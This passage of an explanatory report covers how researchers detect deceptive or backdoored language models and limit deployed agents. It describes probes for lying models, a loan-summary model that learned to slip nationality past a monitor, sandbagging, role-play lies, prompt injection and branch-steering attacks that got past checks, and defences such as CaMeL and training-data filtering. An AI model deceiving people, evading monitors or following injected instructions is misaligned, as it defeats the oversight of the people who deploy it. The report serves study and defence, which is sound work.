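A probe modelled on one from Anthropic read the activations at the end of each question. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21% and the original, harmless model 33%. But in layers 10 to 15 it flagged the harmless model 83% of the time, so the result depends heavily on the choice of layers. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests the test used as few as four questions.

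A second probe read the activations after the model had written its response. It always flagged the liar and never flagged the fanatic. But when Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a hand-written one with the same meaning, the probe always flagged the fanatic too. A change of wording should not have reversed the first result if sincere belief explained it. The fanatic's own text also scored about 10 on a scale where typical deceptive answers score 0 and typical honest ones score 1. A score so far outside the range may mean only that the text was unlike anything used to calibrate the probe. Haralambiev reports similar results for Gemma 3 4B, a model from another developer.

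The general point remains plausible despite this weak evidence, because a probe for dishonesty has nothing to detect in a model that is sincere about a harmful aim. But a model that sees no harm in its aim also has less reason to hide it, so ordinary tests may reveal it. The fanatic model in this experiment, for example, explained itself before every insult.

### When researchers cannot tell which statements are deceptive

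To measure a deception detector's accuracy, researchers need examples that they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has the right examples yet. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system acts as it does because of what it expects someone to believe as a result. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead is following an instinct. A sleeper agent may be more like the opossum, so a detector that works on sleeper agents may not detect strategic deception.

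One of their examples closely resembles the bank's situation. A model summarised loan applications, and a second copy of it made decisions from the summaries. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to get the information past the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but say only further investigation could settle it.

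Role-play causes another difficulty, because many experiments obtain lies by putting a model in a fictional situation. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to conceal, it lied to the president. But it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it may not have been trying to deceive anybody. Instructions can also change what a model treats as true. After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was so hard to persuade otherwise that Smith and colleagues think its false answers are better described as honest.

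Researchers could use a model's written reasoning to label examples as honest or deceptive, but they would then label as honest any deception that the model did not write down. They could train a model to lie, but this may teach only a reflex. If they also train it not to confess, they lose one of the main ways to check that it believes something different from what it says.

Smith and colleagues allow that an existing detector might already work on strategic deception, but its developers could not demonstrate that it does. The developers would therefore struggle to justify an expensive decision, such as delaying a release, based on its alarm.

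### From planted cases to the worst case

Finding deliberately planted behaviour shows that hidden behaviour in trained models is not always as hard to detect as the theorems allow, but it doesn't contradict these worst-case results. Being able to detect Anthropic's sleeper agents would not help a probe detect the obfuscated functions in ARC's proof.

A tool's success rate on planted cases is also weak evidence of how often it will miss faults in the next model. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the 14 behaviours in their 56 models and decided how to plant them, so the models are not a random sample of the faults that training produces. Even if a tool found the hidden behaviour in all 56, the 3/n rule's upper limit of about 5% on its miss rate would not apply to the next model.

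The experiments also do not show what happens when an attacker prepares for a particular tool. The UK game did not allow the red team to train its models to evade probes or other white-box methods, but the bank's dishonest firm would be free to do so.

The experiments could make behaviour that arises by itself seem easier or harder to detect than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so more diffuse faults may be harder to find. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons about sandbagging might reveal it in its written reasoning. Their red team's models had no need to reason about it, because training had given them the behaviour directly.

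### How much interpretability can promise

Amodei hopes that interpretability will eventually provide a "brain scan" for AI that would be very likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems. He argues that behaviour alone is poor evidence of deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. In April 2025, he said Anthropic's goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years. By then, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

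Neel Nanda (2025) responded to Amodei's essay the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He does not expect current research, in interpretability or any other area, to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He still thinks interpretability deserves investment as one of several layers of defence. Nanda later added a correction, saying that he had set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, but that on a closer reading Amodei's essay does not make so strong a claim.

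The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because finding most problems is a lower standard than high reliability. A scan that caught 90% of deceptive models would meet Anthropic's goal but miss one in ten. A second method would catch some of these, but like the separately written programs, the two methods might fail on the same cases, especially if both read the same activations.

Nanda's later work follows from his view. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), he explained that his team was giving up the aim of understanding models completely, in favour of methods it could test on current models against concrete safety goals.

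A developer with a reliable scan would still have to decide what to do about a model that failed it. In the discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one researcher doubted that evidence from a model's internals alone would convince other people that the model was deceptive. The researcher also noted that a developer might want to keep using a model it knew was scheming, and that interpretability does not obviously help make that safe.

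## Restricting permissions and knowledge in deployed systems

No developer has a reliable scan for hidden faults, so some limit what a system can do or know instead. The best-documented case is the defence against prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider places instructions in text that an AI agent reads and the agent follows them. Suppose the bank turns its language model into an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up accounts and sends messages. Anyone who has the bank's email address can then send the model instructions, and the model may follow them even if the firm that sold it was honest.

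### Why a complete fix is unlikely

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

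Two weeks later, OpenAI took the same view of attacks on its Atlas web browser, whose agent can click and type in the user's accounts. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

These are engineering judgements about current language models, and a new kind of model that kept instructions apart from data could overturn them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers reliable guarantees for general-purpose agents unlikely as long as agents and their defences rely on the current class of models.

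Newer models resist attacks better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. Without extra defences, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The 3/n rule would put GPT-5.5's failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for attacks like those in the test, and real attackers adapt. The paper also cites a large public competition in 2026 in which attackers had some success against every frontier model.

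David C therefore advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do, using safeguards that do not rely on a language model. One simple rule is that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. While reading a stranger's email, the bank's agent would have only the powers the bank would give the stranger. The Record reports that someone who made one such proposal admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

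OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out where possible, give it narrow tasks, and check its requests for confirmation carefully. OpenAI's own work on Atlas relies more on training. The company built an automated attacker that learns from its successes and failures, and it trains the agent to resist the attacks the attacker finds. This makes successful attacks harder to find, but gives no guarantee about those that remain.

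### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, does offer a guarantee. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models. Suppose a bank employee asks the agent to send the complaints manager a summary of the latest email from a customer:

1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the summary to the manager. The planning model never reads the email.
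2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it.
3. To get the summary, the interpreter passes the email to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the email inherits the email's labels, so the summary also counts as untrusted and confidential.
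5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the rules for that tool. One rule might block any message containing a customer's data unless the recipient may read that data. The manager may, so the interpreter sends the summary.

Instructions in the email could distort the summary, but they could not add a payment, because the plan contains no payment and the email cannot change the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the steps allowed by a plan written from trusted information, although untrusted data may still determine which of the planned branches it follows.

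CaMeL only has to track where the text came from, not decide whether the email is an attack. Similarly, the monitor that protects the boot sector only has to recognise a forbidden write.

The fixed plan protects the system only if the planning model is sound. If the dishonest firm supplied that model, a backdoor could make it write a harmful plan by itself. The rules in step 5 would still apply, because the interpreter enforces them on any plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove in *The LLMbda Calculus* that, in their successor to CaMeL, even a fully compromised model cannot break the rules on sensitive tools, provided that its plan does not use a special override. Protection against a backdoored or deceptively aligned planner therefore has to come from the rules.

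### What the protection costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which a coordinating agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

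These tests had no rules on tools, so the loss comes from fixing the plan in advance. An agent often discovers that it needs another step only after reading a result, when it is too late to add one. Stronger models anticipate more of these cases, which probably explains why they lose less.

The rules can make an agent even less useful. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its rules on, it completed 18 of 48 attempts with each of two models, about half as many as with the rules off. The rules blocked every attack. But with one of the models, CaMeL had withstood 138 of 141 of the more difficult attacks without them, so stopping the last three meant completing about half as many tasks. A bank might accept that trade-off for large payments, but probably not for routine correspondence.

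TypeGuard, which checks an agent's programs with a programming language's type system, has the same problem as CaMeL. It completed 15 of 21 messaging tasks without its rules and 8 with them. Its developers observed that many tasks involve flows of information "that no secure policy would admit". For example, if a user wants the agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, untrusted text has to determine the payment, which a strict rule forbids.

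### Agents that operate a screen

Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL by having the planner write branches for everything it expected might appear, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo.

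Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, counting a task as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On a single attempt, the figure was 28%. The design also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Rules are also difficult to write for such an agent. "Send an email" has a clear meaning, but a click at a certain position might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore relied on a fixed plan without rules. This prevented the agent from taking steps that the planner never wrote, but an attacker could still misuse the steps that it did write. In what they call branch steering, false information on the screen leads the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation.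 They tried to detect this by comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code, and by asking a second model to check the first, but their own attacks got past both checks.

### Gaps in the tracking, and two repairs

CaMeL's labels can also miss some flows of information. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. Leaving the variable unchanged then also reveals something about the balance, but as Garby and colleagues point out, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program changes it. CaMeL also restarts failed runs from outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a run fails can depend on a secret, so repeated runs can reveal more and more of it. This is a modern case of Lampson's covert channels. CaMeL's designers had not proved that their tracking was complete.

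Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved that, in every program written in it, changing secret data does not change the probability of anything an unauthorised observer can see, except by affecting whether the program finishes. They also proved that changing untrusted data does not change the probability of trusted results, with the same exception. The proof assistant Lean checked the proofs, which cover the same interpreter that runs the agent.

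Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules on. This was partly because of the override, which lets a plan declare a particular untrusted value trusted; without it, Randori completed noticeably fewer tasks. A reviewer can find each use of the override in the plan, but the planning model decides when to use it. They acknowledge that nothing in their theory stops a careless planner from using it too freely.

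Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap, which appears when several agents work together. One agent's untrusted data can end up in its message to another agent, which treats the whole message as its user's instructions. Each agent may satisfy CaMeL's guarantee while the system as a whole does not. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

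Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner reads only the instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from being put into them. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The change lowered success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL still depends on CaMeL's labelling, which is incomplete, so for now the guarantee is stronger for the design than for the software.

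### Harm through permitted actions

With Randori in place, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures came from a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The agent made a payment the user would not have wanted. Without the override, Randori would have blocked that payment, but it would also have blocked payment of every genuine bill that arrived in the same way.

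A system that tracks only where text comes from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one if both arrive in the same file. Garby and colleagues note that the evaluations of four independent systems, including CaMeL and Randori, all ended with a few such cases left over, which they interpret as the limit of what controlling information flow can achieve. Somebody would have to inspect the bill and judge whether it was plausible.

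### Limiting what a model knows

Controls on a model's tools are of little use once people can download its weights and run it themselves, because they can leave the controls out. They can also retrain the model to undo its safety training. A developer who publishes the weights may therefore prefer that the model never learns the most dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on biological knowledge related to weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. The filter used a list of key terms that a larger model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant documents. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The strict version of the filter discarded all the others. A milder version used a small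 classifier to keep harmless documents among them in the last stage of training, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The standard test of this knowledge is multiple-choice, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model could not compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

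The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Such suppression usually fails within several hundred steps of further training, and one method failed quickly even when the further training used only ordinary Wikipedia text.

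O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps takes little computing, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think finding good training material may be the bigger obstacle, because the test questions and the collection of papers together cost over $200,000 to produce.

A developer who suspects sandbagging can also test whether the model resists retraining. In the UK game, training on a single correct answer unlocked the password-locked model. If a model still fails after thousands of steps of training on a subject, it probably lacks the knowledge, whether or not it is trying to sandbag.

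### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An agent that can search the web could therefore recover some of what the filter removed. Adding a suppression method stopped the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

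Filtering training data also seems to remove knowledge much better than it removes tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that answering a technical question requires precise information found in a small number of documents, whereas toxic behaviour requires no such information. If so, filtering would not prevent deceptive alignment, though it could reduce the harm a deceptively aligned model can do.

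Filtering training data still requires inspection, because somebody has to decide which documents are dangerous. But mistakes matter less than they do when filtering prompts. A model may learn little from one missed document among hundreds of millions, while one missed jailbreak can produce a complete answer. Most people who write scientific papers are also not trying to get past the filter. O'Brien and colleagues were able to remove far more than necessary, though they warn that this may have effects that standard tests do not measure. They also used an existing test as their target, which let them avoid the hardest question of where to draw the line between dangerous and useful biology.

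### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to remove because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to remove it from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

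The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

One likely reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from an existing model. The company's announcement on the Kimi website describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the cuts probably did not affect what K3 had already learned. Another likely reason is that Moonshot wanted to keep the model's programming ability, and a model that can find and fix a fault in unfamiliar software already has much of what it needs to exploit one. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

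The benefit to the public also depends on what other developers release. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so an attacker could use that model instead. Nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, so Moonshot can't tighten the limit later if 81% proves too high.

### Pressure to widen permissions

A company that controls its own agent has the opposite problem, because it can loosen the limits at any time. Every blocked task gives somebody a reason to ask for an exception. Systems that control information flow often include exceptions by design. For example, Microsoft's FIDES has an option to let through untrusted values that are limited to a few possibilities, such as yes or no, because they can carry little influence. Garby and colleagues consider these exceptions defensible, but warn that a reviewer may be unable to tell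 a harmless one from a real leak.

Asking the user to approve risky steps keeps more tasks possible, and both OpenAI and TypeGuard's developers recommend it. But Tallam and Miller point out that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. They propose letting the agent read public data freely, asking the user to quickly confirm changes to their own files, and reserving full checks for steps that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. Someone still has to sort every tool into one of these groups. A large organisation may have hundreds of tools, each with its own rules, and Tallam and Miller expect those rules to become inconsistent over time.

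### Keeping inspection alongside constraint

David C recommends that organisations keep detailed logs of what a model reads and writes and which tools it uses, even after limiting its powers. An attacker usually needs several attempts, and each attempt that a rule blocks leaves a record. A bank that notices a series of refused payments can investigate before one gets through. A detector doesn't have to catch every attack, because the rules limit the damage from those it misses.

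Inspecting the logs can also show where the rules are wrong. If staff approve the same exception fifty times a day, the bank can write a narrower rule that allows it safely. It can also tighten a rule if a permitted action is causing losses.

Some constraints also make inspection easier. CaMeL produces its whole plan before the agent acts, so a person or another program can read the plan first. An employee could check the plan for the complaint summary in a few seconds. The plans that Foerster and colleagues needed for operating a screen averaged 213 lines of code, and few people would read that much before every task.
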